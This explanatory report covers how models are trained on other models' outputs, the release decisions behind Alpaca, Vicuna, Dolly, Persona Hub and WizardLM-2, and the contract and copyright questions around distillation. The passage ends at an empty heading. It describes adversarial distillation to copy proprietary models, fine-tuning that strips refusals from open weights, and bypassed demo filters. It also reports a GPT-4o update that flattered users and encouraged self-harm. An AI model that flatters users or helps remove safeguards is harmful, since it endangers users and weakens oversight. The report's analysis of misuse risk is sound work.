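# Releasing models and datasets built from another AI model's outputs, and judging their potential for misuse

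## What it means to train a model on another model's outputs

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. To train the model, a developer runs text through it and adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers also known as weights, so that its predictions fit the text better. People wrote nearly all the training text for early models, but developers now get a good part of it from other language models because the right kind of human writing is slow and expensive to commission. Many models that anyone can download today learned partly from text that a stronger model wrote.

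Before publishing such a model or the dataset used to train it, a developer needs to determine whether contracts and the law allow publication, and whether publication is safe given what other people could do with the material.

*Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) defines synthetic data as data generated by a language model and then used to train the same model or another one. The model that generates the data is the teacher, and the model trained on it is the student. To make a student, a developer usually takes an existing model, called the base model, and trains it further on a smaller, more targeted dataset, which is called fine-tuning. When the aim is to pass the teacher's abilities on to the student, the process is called distillation. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) gives the example of using GPT-4 to generate training data for a new open-source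 model.

Distillation once usually required a copy of the teacher, because the student learned to match the probabilities that the teacher assigned to every possible next token, or the activity of its inner layers. Training on the teacher's written output alone, called "black-box" distillation, is now more common, according to *Pedagogically-Inspired Data Synthesis for Language Model Knowledge Distillation* (2026). Anyone with an account and a budget can do this, even when the teacher is a proprietary model that its owner offers only as a service under terms of use.

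Owners of proprietary models object to some of this. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), from an industry body of leading AI developers, distinguishes authorised from adversarial distillation. Authorised distillation happens inside one company or under a permissive licence. In adversarial distillation, malicious actors copy a model's abilities, often covertly and in breach of the provider's terms. Neither category covers a researcher who breaks a provider's terms to collect harmless algebra solutions, because the researcher is unauthorised but not malicious.

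### One pipeline, step by step

Much of today's practice comes from a method that *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) applied to GPT-3, an OpenAI model that could continue a text but could barely follow an instruction.

1. The researchers and their labmates wrote 175 tasks by hand, each an instruction with one worked example.
2. They showed GPT-3 eight instructions at a time, six from the human-written set and two that GPT-3 had produced in earlier rounds, and had it continue with new ones.
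3. GPT-3 then wrote an input and an answer for each new instruction. For classification tasks the researchers reversed the order, so that GPT-3 chose the label first and wrote a matching input afterwards. Without that change the inputs leaned towards one label: asked for sentences to check for grammar errors, GPT-3 mostly wrote correct ones.
4. Automatic filters discarded any instruction whose wording overlapped too closely with an existing one, along with tasks about images or graphs, duplicates, and answers that merely repeated the input. The survivors joined the pool, and the cycle began again.
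5. After the pool had grown to 52,445 instructions with 82,439 worked examples, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them.

The model's score for overlap with reference answers rose from 6.8 to 39.9 on 119 kinds of task not included in its training. An early version of InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained with private user data and human annotations, scored 40.8. A few days' worth of human writing, expanded by a model, was therefore enough to score nearly as high as a much more expensive effort.

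The data behind this result contained many errors. One of the researchers checked 200 examples and judged that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the answers were correct and acceptable. All parts were valid in 54% of the examples. Wang and colleagues suggest that even faulty examples taught the model the right format. The filters described in the paper removed repetition and malformed text but did not check for harmful content, which matters more than the errors to anyone thinking of publishing such a dataset.

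In Self-Instruct, the teacher and the student were the same model. Soon after, Alpaca's developers used the method with a separate, stronger teacher, collecting answers from OpenAI's text-davinci-003, as *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023) describes.

Current pipelines follow the same basic steps with better checks. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) used DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to write both the tasks and the full records of an AI agent solving them at the command line. The researchers removed any task that shared a run of fourteen words or word fragments with the benchmark they planned to use, and any answer that revealed the teacher model's identity. For tasks with automatic tests, they also tried keeping only the solutions that passed, whereas Wang and colleagues had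 no such way to tell right answers from wrong ones.

### What a teacher can contribute

A teacher model can do more than write answers. Olmo 3, a family of models released by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), shows four uses of teacher models, which we can see because *Olmo 3* (2025) documents the data unusually fully.

The simplest use of another model is to generate questions and answers. Ai2 used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to turn discussions from academic Reddit forums into multiple-choice questions. It also used Qwen2.5 32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to write comprehension questions about Wikipedia passages.

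A teacher can also supply reasoning traces, the intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer. These give the student more than the answer alone because they show a way to reach it. Ai2 took traces from the open-weight models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, and from OpenAI's proprietary GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. According to the Frontier Model Forum, companies usually hide their models' full traces from users, and people who want to copy a model try to extract them.

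In preference training, the student receives pairs of answers to the same question and learns to favour the better one. Often a teacher model decides which is better. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, Ai2 instead labelled the answers by their source, treating those from Qwen3 32B as preferred and those from the far smaller Qwen3 0.6B as rejected. Ai2 had found that further fine-tuning on Qwen3 32B's traces made its model worse, but training on the contrast between strong and weak answers still improved it.

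In reinforcement learning, the student model writes its own answers, and training reinforces those that score well. A program can grade some answers by checking a sum or running code. For open-ended conversation, Ai2 used Qwen3 32B as a judge that gave each answer a score between 0 and 1. The judge's scores shape the student even if none of its writing enters the dataset, so a developer who lists only the models that wrote training text will omit the models used as judges.

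### How common synthetic data is in open models

*Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. It audits four well-documented releases: Olmo 3, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, the research assistant DR Tulu and Hugging Face's small model SmolLM3. An automated system built for the audit read each release's papers, code and model cards (the descriptive documents published with models), noted every model and dataset that went into the release, and then repeated the search for each of those. Of 1,654 verified links, 350 were operations on training data, such as generating, filtering or rewriting it, and only 28 were cases of one model starting from another's weights. For each release, between 75% and 82% of the links led outside the organisation that made it.

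Some of these links surprised the developers. The main text of DR Tulu's paper names OpenAI models as the source of its training data, but an appendix also mentions records from a tool called ScholarQA, whose code calls Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default. SmolLM3 learned from web pages about mathematics selected by a small classifier, which had learned from ratings by Meta's Llama 3. SmolLM3's model card does not mention Llama.

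Large models are also trained this way. In June, NVIDIA (2026) published Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has 550 billion parameters. NVIDIA used synthetic data both in the model's initial training on about 20 trillion tokens and in its later fine-tuning. The model card names the teachers for many datasets, mostly open-weight models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3 and DeepSeek. It lists Gemini 3 and GPT-5 for one privately supplied dataset about search, and for several others it lists the teacher as "undisclosed" or "unknown".

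NVIDIA also publishes much of this data, and other developers build on it, so one teacher's output can reach students whose developers never queried that teacher. In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), NVIDIA's specialised and instruction datasets make up 12.7% of the training mix. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes another open model that uses the instruction dataset. Qwen3 and DeepSeek models generated that dataset, and its licence conditions apply to any published model trained on it.

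The most extreme approach is to train a model entirely on synthetic text, using human writing only as raw material. For *It's All Training* (2026), the French company PleIAs and its academic partners expanded 58,698 Wikipedia articles into almost 80 billion tokens of synthetic text and trained a family of models on nothing else. The researchers fine-tuned two helper models on the outputs of a frontier model (one of the most capable then available), then used them to generate the text in bulk. Both the dataset and the trained models are public.

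Nobody knows what share of all open models has such ancestry. Adhikesaven and colleagues could trace only what developers declare, and they picked releases with good records, while most releases have poor ones. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) counts 1.92 million models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, and finds that 7.1% declare their training datasets in the site's metadata. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, found that models that disclosed available training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Undeclared distillation also continues among leading developers. The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* names DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which both publish leading open-weight models, in its account of Chinese labs trying to extract the abilities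 of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

### Why release is a separate question

Publishing a student model, unlike training it, changes who has control. In an open-weight release, the developer lets anyone download and run the trained weights. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves "open source" for releases that also include the training data and code. The Open Source Initiative's own definition of the term calls for a data recipe, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds that none of sixteen notable open releases provides one that meets the definition.

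A proprietary teacher model runs on its owner's computers, so the owner can filter requests and answers, watch for misuse, close accounts that break the terms of use, and quickly change the model. A student model that users have downloaded isn't protected by these controls. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a developer can ship filters with the weights, but users can trivially switch them off, and no one can centrally monitor what users do with their copies.

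Developers also cannot recall copies of a model after publishing its weights. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the previous version. If the same faults had appeared in gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published, the company could have issued a better model but could not have removed the old one from other people's computers. This permanence also lets outside researchers study the exact model for as long as they like, and Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with making independent safety research on a near-frontier model possible. A published dataset is just as hard to withdraw, and strangers can use it to train further student models that its publisher will never see.

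Because a mistake is permanent, the developer has to judge beforehand how much the release could help someone do harm. This abuse potential has three parts.

The first consideration is the model's ability to help a person with bad intentions. Distillation raises this ability, and open models as a group are not far behind the best proprietary ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to reach scores that proprietary models had already achieved. On December 3, 2026, the lag was 93 days for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo.

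Readiness to comply is whether the published model goes along with a harmful request or refuses it. Distillation can transfer ability and readiness to different degrees. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a student may keep a teacher's strong coding skills but pick up little or none of its safety training.

The last part is the effort needed to remove any safeguards the model has. A user who has the weights can fine-tune the model to stop refusing requests, and Casper and colleagues report thousands of open-weight text models that people have modified for this purpose. They think enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so a developer can only hope to make removal burdensome. For a dataset, all three parts apply to the models that someone could train on it.

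None of this determines whether a developer has permission to use the outputs. SwallowMath is a collection of mathematical web pages that Llama models rewrote for clarity. It seems hard to misuse, yet the Llama licence restricts its use, and Ai2 recreated it with Qwen3 before training Olmo 3. The recreated version worked slightly better in Ai2's tests.

OpenThinker3-7B is the reverse case, with no apparent licensing problem but a low safety score. Its developers fine-tuned it on reasoning traces from the openly available QwQ-32B. Ai2, which discarded examples with non-commercial or unclear licences, reused traces from the same collection. In Ai2's tests, OpenThinker3-7B scored 94.5 on a standard mathematics benchmark, close to the 95.1 of Ai2's own model of that size, but on safety it scored 31.6 against 70.7. A model with seven billion parameters may be too weak for its compliance with harmful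 requests to matter much, but a clean licence is not evidence either way.

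## What earlier developers released, withheld and withdrew

Since early 2023, several developers have had to decide how much of a student model and its training data to publish, and some wrote down their reasons. Enough time has passed to see how other people used what was released.

### Alpaca

In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University announced Alpaca, a small model that followed everyday instructions about as well as a commercial one and cost less than $600 to make. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues write in *Alpaca* that academics wanted to study why such models produce false statements, stereotypes and toxic language, but had no accessible model that came close to the commercial ones.

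Their base model was the seven-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, which Meta had made available to researchers earlier that year. To produce the training data, they had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 write 52,000 instructions with answers, using a simplified version of Self-Instruct. They paid OpenAI less than $500 for this. Fine-tuning took three hours on eight data-centre graphics processors, which would have cost less than $100 to rent from most cloud providers.

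The five student authors then compared Alpaca with its teacher, text-davinci-003. In a blind comparison of paired answers, they preferred Alpaca's 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times. The test instructions covered tasks such as writing emails and social media posts, and the researchers warned that the comparison was limited in scale and diversity. The result did not show that Alpaca knew as much as text-davinci-003. Alpaca seemed to invent facts more often, and it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, although the city had not been the capital for decades.

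Taori and colleagues published Alpaca's training data and code. They withheld the weights while they asked Meta for guidance, but let the public try the model through an online demo. They allowed only academic research and gave three reasons for barring commercial use. The first was that LLaMA's licence was non-commercial, and the second was that OpenAI's terms prohibited using text-davinci-003's output to develop competing models. The third, which permission from Meta and OpenAI would not have resolved, was that the researchers had not designed adequate safety measures and so did not consider Alpaca ready for general use.

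The Alpaca demo had two technical protections. A filter built on OpenAI's moderation service blocked content that OpenAI's policies class as harmful, and a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the wording, gave others some chance of recognising the model's output. The researchers admitted that people could bypass both if they had the weights or trained a similar model themselves, but they still hoped to set an example for other developers.

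The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023) reports that the team closed the demo on March 21, about a week after it opened, because of hosting costs and "the inadequacies of our content filters". The researchers could shut down the demo because it ran on their own computers, but the data and code stayed online, and anyone who trained a model on that data did so without the demo's filter or watermark.

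### Whether a cheap recipe makes the rest harmless

In defending the release, Taori and colleagues accepted that publishing the recipe was risky, because it showed everyone, including people with bad intentions, how easily they could build such a model. But publication also alerted researchers who could work on defences, and Taori and colleagues judged that the benefits to research outweighed the risk. They argued that once the recipe was public, releasing the data, weights and code added minimal further risk, because the recipe was simple enough for others to follow anyway. This is an early version of the marginal-risk argument, which compares a release with what people can already obtain.

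The argument that the data adds little risk depends on the researchers' earlier decision to publish the recipe, so it gives no reassurance to a reader who thinks the recipe itself is dangerous. In Alpaca's case, that decision was fairly easy to defend. The Self-Instruct method was already public, and Douwe Kiela, an adjunct professor at Stanford, told The Stanford Daily that "the race was on" as soon as LLaMA appeared and that somebody was going to be first.

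It also depends on whether other people can and would repeat the work. By early April, according to The Stanford Daily, more than 2,400 users had copied Alpaca's code repository, and a Stanford graduate had published Alpaca-LoRA, a variant that could run on a $55 Raspberry Pi computer. But these people were building on published material, so their work doesn't show that they could have repeated Stanford's from a description. The software company Databricks trained its first Dolly model for $30 on Stanford's published data, according to its announcement, reposted in Stephen's Lighthouse's *Free Dolly*. It therefore avoided the most expensive part of the recipe, collecting data from OpenAI. This hardly matters for a dataset that cost less than $500, so the argument still holds. If the data had cost $5 million, publishing it would have given strangers something that few of them could have made.

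Alpaca's weights are a harder case because they were LLaMA's weights after three hours of further training, and Meta was deciding case by case who could have LLaMA. Tatsunori Hashimoto, one of Alpaca's developers, told the newspaper that much of the model's performance came from LLaMA and that the base model was still the bottleneck. Publishing the weights would have given everyone a capable base model that nobody could have built for the $600 spent on data and fine-tuning. That figure alone makes the weights look much easier to replace than they were.

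The argument fails when the student is expensive to train. NVIDIA describes how it trained Nemotron 3 Ultra, but very few organisations could afford to repeat the work, so the weights give most people something that the description cannot. There is also a problem when the student is more capable. If a cheap recipe produces a model that could do serious harm, the low cost is a reason to keep the recipe private, and it is not reassuring that the data adds little to the recipe.

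Training even a cheap, weak model takes some skill, so someone planning to send fraudulent messages may have $600 to spend and still prefer to download a finished model. Taori and colleagues listed spam, fraud and disinformation among the risks of their demo, and convenience matters a good deal for these uses.

### Working around other companies' terms

Vicuna appeared on March 30, 2023. Its developers published the weights but withheld the data, almost the opposite of what Alpaca's developers did. LMSYS's announcement, *Vicuna* (2023), describes how a group of university researchers fine-tuned LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations with ChatGPT. Users had posted these on a website called ShareGPT, so the researchers did not have to pay OpenAI to generate them. They adapted Alpaca's training code for longer conversations and spent about $300 training the 13-billion-parameter version.

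LMSYS evaluated Vicuna by asking GPT-4 to score its answers and ChatGPT's to 80 questions. Vicuna's total was 92% of ChatGPT's, but LMSYS called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific" and noted that GPT-4 was poor at judging mathematics and code.

According to its version notes, LMSYS first published Vicuna's weights as differences from LLaMA's to comply with LLaMA's licence. For each parameter, the file held the amount to add to LLaMA's value to get Vicuna's. The LMSYS *Vicuna Model Card* warns that nobody can use this file alone. Users who already had LLaMA ran a short script to add the two sets of numbers. In June 2023, LMSYS began publishing complete weights, although that version still used the original LLaMA as its base. The notes give no reason for the change.

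Publishing only Vicuna's differences from LLaMA's weights addressed a licensing problem, because Meta still decided who received LLaMA and could therefore assemble the model. It did not restrict what those people did with Vicuna. LMSYS acknowledged that it had not done enough to guarantee safety or to reduce toxicity and bias. To address this, it used OpenAI's moderation service to screen what users typed into the online demo, but the downloadable version had no such screening.

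LMSYS said it had no plan to release the conversations, but didn't explain why. Privacy may have been one reason, because the conversations came from real users and LMSYS listed ShareGPT's privacy practices alongside OpenAI's terms among the conditions on its demo. Keeping the data private did little to prevent copying, since LMSYS had collected it through interfaces that were open to anyone.

Databricks replaced the data, which took more work. After it released the first Dolly, customers asked whether they could use the model commercially. Databricks thought the answer was "probably not!" because the Alpaca data used to train it came from OpenAI's models. Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023) notes that many open competitors to ChatGPT had the same problem. No court had yet tested whether OpenAI could enforce its terms of use, but a company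 building a product may not want to risk being the first to face such a case.

Databricks therefore held a contest among its roughly 5,000 employees, as SiliconANGLE's *Databricks releases Dolly 2.0, an open-source AI like ChatGPT for commercial use* (2023) describes. In March and April 2023, participants produced about 15,000 pairs of instructions and answers, which included answers to open questions, summaries of Wikipedia passages, love letters, poems and songs. The company also switched to a base model from the Pythia family, made by the research group EleutherAI. In April it published Dolly 2.0's weights, data and training code for commercial use.

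The new data served its purpose, though with some loss of quality. Databricks concedes in the model card that Dolly 2.0 is "not a state-of-the-art model", although it followed instructions surprisingly well. Microsoft Azure's *databricks-dolly-v2-12b* warns that the model may produce objectionable content, especially if a user explicitly asks for it, because its base model had learned from a large collection of internet text. Employees wrote every fine-tuning example, and the developer had clear rights to all of them, but this did not remove what the base model had already learned.

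Databricks later put the same kind of clause in its own licence for DBRX, a larger model that it also let people download. The licence forbids them to use DBRX's output to improve any large language model other than DBRX and models derived from it. A developer who trained a student model on DBRX's answers would face the same question that Databricks had faced with Alpaca's data.

### Publishing a small part of a dataset

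Alpaca's developers thought that their data added little to a public recipe. In June 2024, Chan, Wang and colleagues at Tencent, a Chinese technology company, published their recipe in *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas* but held back nearly all of the data. A model given the same request many times tends to repeat itself, which is a common problem with synthetic data. They found that adding a persona, a short description of an imagined person, produces more varied results. Asked for a mathematics problem, a model given the persona of a moving company driver writes about fuel and distances, and one given the persona of a chemist writes about reaction rates.

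The researchers built Persona Hub by showing a language model a huge number of web pages and asking who would be likely to read, write or like each one. To find people who leave few traces online, such as children, they then asked who would have a close relationship with each persona, and repeated this up to six steps from the original. After removing near-duplicates, they had just over a billion persona descriptions.

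In one experiment, the team used 1.09 million personas from the collection to prompt GPT-4 to write mathematics problems. They then had GPT-4o solve the problems and fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on 1.07 million of the results. The fine-tuned model scored 64.9% on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version of Qwen2 at the same size scored 49.6%, a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo scored 64.5% and GPT-4o scored 76.6%. In this one subject, the fine-tuned model was about level with a leading proprietary model from a few months earlier, though still behind the model that wrote its solutions.

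Chan and colleagues released 200,000 personas, about one in 5,000 of their collection, along with 175,000 samples of synthetic data. They said they were open to releasing more when they could better assess the risks. Their main concern was that someone could use the full collection to question a proprietary model on almost every subject, record the answers, and copy much of its knowledge and ability. Because a model's answers partly reflect the text it learned from, the same process could also expose its training data. They added that text in so many different styles would be harder to recognise as machine-made, which could help people spread misinformation.

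Most of this harm would fall on the owners of leading models, who would lose business. The paper does not examine in any detail the separate risk that a student model helps someone commit fraud or build a weapon. Withholding the data did cause some delay. Anyone could follow the published method, but running a language model over a huge collection of web pages costs far more than Alpaca's $500, and the released sample was too small to repeat even the mathematics experiment at full size.

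The restriction lasted about eight months. In February 2025 the team released another 370 million personas, more than 1,800 times as many as before, and described them as experts with extraordinary skills. In a May 2025 revision of the paper, Ge, Chan and colleagues (2024) list the new release and drop the sentence about first assessing the risks. They kept the disclaimer on the opening page, which describes "a high risk" that people will use such data to replicate a model's abilities. Circumstances may have changed, since powerful open-weight models had become common and there was less to gain from copying a proprietary one. But the original paper did not state what evidence would justify releasing more, so outsiders cannot tell whether the team met its condition or abandoned it.

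### A model that Microsoft could not take back

On April 15, 2024, a team at Microsoft Research Asia released WizardLM-2. The largest version had 141 billion parameters and was fine-tuned from Mixtral 8x22B, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. The developers said they had trained it with a "fully AI powered synthetic training system". In their own comparison, people rated its answers only slightly below those of a recent GPT-4 model.

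Microsoft deleted the model within hours. In an apology reproduced by Android Authority, the team said it had not released a model for months, was unfamiliar with the new process, and had accidentally missed the required toxicity testing. According to a news report excerpted on Slashdot, that process requires Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board to approve every model before publication and to test whether it can carry out harmful tasks, such as creating violent or disturbing content.

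By the time Microsoft deleted WizardLM-2, several people had downloaded it and put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports. The model's Apache 2.0 licence let anyone copy and redistribute it. The deletion also attracted attention, and OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* describes Reddit users "clamoring for the model they presumed was toxic".

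OctoAI, which was already offering WizardLM-2 to customers, had the testing firm Vijil run the kind of toxicity check that Microsoft had missed. Vijil used 9,900 prompts chosen to provoke insults, threats, profanity and similar output, and had another model judge the answers. WizardLM-2 scored 98.33 out of 100, where higher is less toxic, and the base version of Mixtral 8x22B scored 89.46. Fine-tuning on synthetic data seems to have made this model less toxic. OctoAI also reports a score of 92.93 for an older instruction-tuned Mixtral model, which looks like a mistake because the nine category scores it lists for that model average 98.5, about the same as WizardLM-2's.

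These results suggest that Microsoft's lapse did little damage, but they cover only part of what the board was supposed to check. A model that avoids insults can still write a convincing fraudulent email or working malicious code. The test included only 50 adversarial attacks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. WizardLM-2 failed two of them, and this was the only category in which it did worse than both Mixtral models. OctoAI also had a commercial interest in reassuring its customers.

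Copies are still available more than two years later. Hugging Face's *WizardLM 2 8x22B* shows 9,808 downloads of one copy in a month. That copy's model card, which the uploader copied from Microsoft's, names neither the teacher models nor any safety tests, so people who download it today know no more about its risks than those who rushed to save it in 2024. Hosted access has been easier to end. According to OpenRouter's *WizardLM-2 8x22B*, no provider has offered the model through that service since November 18, 2026, but people can still run their own copies.

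### What the decisions have in common

Licences and terms of use shaped these releases more than concern about misuse did. Stanford held back Alpaca's weights and LMSYS published weight differences because of Meta's licence, and Databricks paid for new data because of OpenAI's terms. Concern about harm led Tencent's team to delay part of its dataset and Microsoft to withdraw a model, but neither restriction lasted long. With a licence, developers can tell who might object and what would satisfy them. Developers worried about misuse had no comparable standard to meet, and Tencent's team did not write one.

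Developers also put their safeguards in their demos, where they were easiest to build. Stanford and LMSYS both screened their demos with OpenAI's moderation service, so they relied for protection on the company whose models had supplied their data. The student models themselves had no equivalent safeguard. Taori and colleagues left red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, for future work.

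Some later developers have measured more before publishing. Ai2 reported safety scores for Olmo 3, which was trained partly on reasoning traces from OpenAI models. Such scores don't measure what a model could do after someone removed its refusals.

The cases differ most in how much the developers could still change afterwards. Stanford closed its demo in a day, but Microsoft could do nothing about copies that were only a few hours old. Developers who held something back could decide later whether to release it. Stanford could wait for Meta's answer about the weights, and Tencent's researchers could watch what people did with 200,000 personas before releasing 370 million more.

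## Finding out whether contracts and law allow publication

It is easier to find out whether a release is permitted than whether it is safe, because companies post their terms of use and model files usually come with licences. Most of the work is finding out which documents apply to a given student model or dataset.

### Tracing the models and their terms

1. List every model that wrote, selected or graded training data. The list has to cover datasets that other people made, whose own descriptions may omit a teacher, as happened with Claude in DR Tulu's case.
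2. Record when each model produced its data and who supplied access to it. A developer may reach the same model through its maker, a cloud company or a routing service, under different contracts.
3. Find the terms that applied on that date, in a web archive if necessary. Meta's licence for Llama 3, from April 2024, forbade using the model's output to improve other language models. Three months later, its licence for Llama 3.1 allowed this with conditions.
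4. Add the base model's licence. If the base model is a modified version of another model, add that model's licence too.
5. For each condition, work out whether it applies only to the developer or also to everyone who downloads the result.

Models used as judges or filters belong on the list because their owners may object to those uses too. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, which accuses Chinese companies of copying Claude, says that DeepSeek had Claude do grading tasks, among other things. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, treats data cleaning and grading as forms of distillation, along with text generation.

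Some entries may stay blank. For example, NVIDIA doesn't name the teacher models for some of its datasets, and nobody can look up the terms of an unknown model. A developer can ask the publisher, but if no answer comes, the developer has to drop the data or accept a risk of unknown size.

### What the providers' terms allow

During 2025, the terms of the three leading US providers all restricted training on their models' outputs. OpenAI barred customers from using output to develop models that compete with its own. Its business terms made an exception for classifiers and similar tools that sort data, but only if the customer did not distribute them. A developer who was allowed to train a classifier could therefore still break the terms by publishing it.

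Anthropic's commercial terms barred customers from using Claude to build a competing product or train a competing model without its approval. Google's terms for the Gemini API, its interface for software developers, also forbade developing competing models. Google's general terms for consumer products prohibited using AI-generated content to develop any machine-learning model. Companies revise these terms often, so anyone with data from 2026 needs to read the 2026 terms.

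Much depends on what "compete" means. A model that identifies crop diseases doesn't compete with ChatGPT, but a general assistant plausibly does, even if its developer gives it away, since OpenAI also publishes open-weight models. In practice, people tolerate a good deal of training on proprietary models' output. CNAS, which wants tough measures against unauthorised distillation, cites Olmo 3 in its discussion of legitimate uses, although Ai2 trained that model partly on the output of proprietary OpenAI models.

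A developer can avoid the problem by choosing a teacher whose licence permits training on its outputs. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence and said that users could distil it. Alibaba's Qwen3 models and OpenAI's gpt-oss models carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which has no clause against training other models on outputs. This is probably one reason the same few teachers recur in the documentation of Olmo 3 and Nemotron. Developers can sometimes change the teacher afterwards, as Ai2 did when it recreated SwallowMath with Qwen3. OpenRouter, a routing service, has a setting that limits requests to models whose owners permit distillation, though CNAS points out that users have to switch it on.

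Some open-weight model licences attach conditions to outputs. Under the Llama 3.1 licence, anyone who distributes a model trained on Llama's output must put "Llama" at the start of its name. Google's licence for Gemma 3 treats a model as a derivative of Gemma if its developer trained it on Gemma's output to make it perform like Gemma. The publisher must then pass on Google's use restrictions to everyone who receives the model, even if it contains none of Gemma's weights.

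The base model's licence applies more directly, since the published file contains a modified version of its weights. A developer who fine-tunes Llama 3.1 has to include Meta's licence with the result and display the words "Built with Llama". These requirements apply even if all the training data is permissively licensed, so the developer cannot offer the whole model under Apache 2.0. Someone who publishes only the dataset does not have to follow a base model's licence, but the teacher's terms still matter.

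### Whether a provider could enforce its terms

Many people have ignored these restrictions, and US courts might not enforce them. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) reports that model companies had suspended some accounts, but none had sought damages or a court order against someone who broke such terms.

They first argue that a model's output mostly has no copyright under US law, and that several companies disclaim any rights in it or assign them to the user. A company that wants to stop someone from training on the output therefore has to rely on its contract. In the United States, contracts fall under state law, and federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. Lawyers call this preemption.

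Courts disagree about how far preemption goes. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit held that a simple contract between two parties is not equivalent to copyright. Many courts have followed this reasoning, under which copyright law would almost never override a contract.

The Second Circuit, which covers New York, took the opposite view in 2022. Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, had sued Google for copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms of service. The court rejected the claim because Genius, which did not own the lyrics, was trying to control copying, which copyright law governs. Henderson and Lemley consider this "almost exactly the same scenario" as distillation, because an AI company would also be using a contract to control text it does not own.

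A 2024 decision in California goes further. The social media company X sued Bright Data for collecting and selling public posts in breach of X's terms. Judge William Alsup ruled against X because its mass terms would create a private copyright system competing with the one Congress enacted. Henderson and Lemley think the same reasoning applies to AI companies. These companies tell users that they own the text a model generates for them, but the companies' terms would give them control of that text even where copyright leaves it free. The terms would also deny other developers the fair-use defence that AI companies invoke when they train on other people's writing.

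Even a valid contract binds only the people who agreed to it. If an account holder posts a collection of ChatGPT's answers and a stranger trains a model on them, the stranger has not agreed to OpenAI's terms. A copyright owner could sue the stranger, but a company with only a contract generally cannot. The company might sue the account holder, particularly one who was helping the stranger get around the terms. It would then have to prove its losses, and the account holder might be an individual who could not pay.

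Restrictions can therefore stop applying further along a chain of models. Suppose a company trains a model on a competitor's outputs without permission and publishes the weights under a permissive licence. A second developer who trains on the new model's outputs has a licence from its publisher and no contract with the competitor. CNAS warns that once one Chinese developer has absorbed an American model's abilities, others can freely distil them from that developer's model.

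An open-source licensor normally enforces its conditions by withdrawing the copyright permission that users need. This may not work for open-weight licences, as Henderson and Lemley doubt that copyright protects model weights either. They expect courts to be more likely to enforce clauses against harmful uses than clauses against competition, because a ban on impersonating people, for instance, protects something other than the right to copy.

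The case for enforceability is stronger than the word "mirage" suggests. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all headquartered in California, within the Ninth Circuit, and legal scholars disagree about whether that circuit follows *ProCD*. Judge Alsup distinguished X's mass terms from a contract negotiated between two sophisticated parties, so his decision offers little protection to a company that has signed an enterprise agreement. Courts are also less willing to override a contract that includes a promise to pay, which commercial API customers have made. Other countries may protect outputs that US law does not. In 2023, a Beijing court recognised copyright in an image that a user had made with an AI system.

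Using a false identity also weakens the argument. Henderson and Lemley explain that, since a 2021 Supreme Court decision, breaking a website's rules does not by itself violate the federal law against computer hacking, but they are discussing people with lawful access. CNAS argues that using fraudulent credentials may count as both wire fraud and hacking. In December 2024, Microsoft sued people who resold stolen access to OpenAI models on its cloud service, though that case concerned deepfake images, not training.

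Unenforceable terms can still influence people who don't want to challenge them. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) proposes voiding problematic terms and penalising companies for the cumulative use of unenforceable ones. Until a court or legislature acts, developers have to judge how much risk they can bear. An academic who publishes a small set of algebra solutions in breach of a provider's terms is more likely to lose an account than to face a lawsuit. For a company selling a product, a dispute could cost far more than new data. Databricks made this judgment when it replaced Alpaca's data for Dolly 2.0.

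Providers also have a reason to hesitate before going to court. They collected much of their own training text from websites, some of which forbid it, and face many lawsuits as a result. Suing over distillation could set a precedent that helps the website owners or voids the provider's own terms.

### The dispute over unauthorised distillation in 2026

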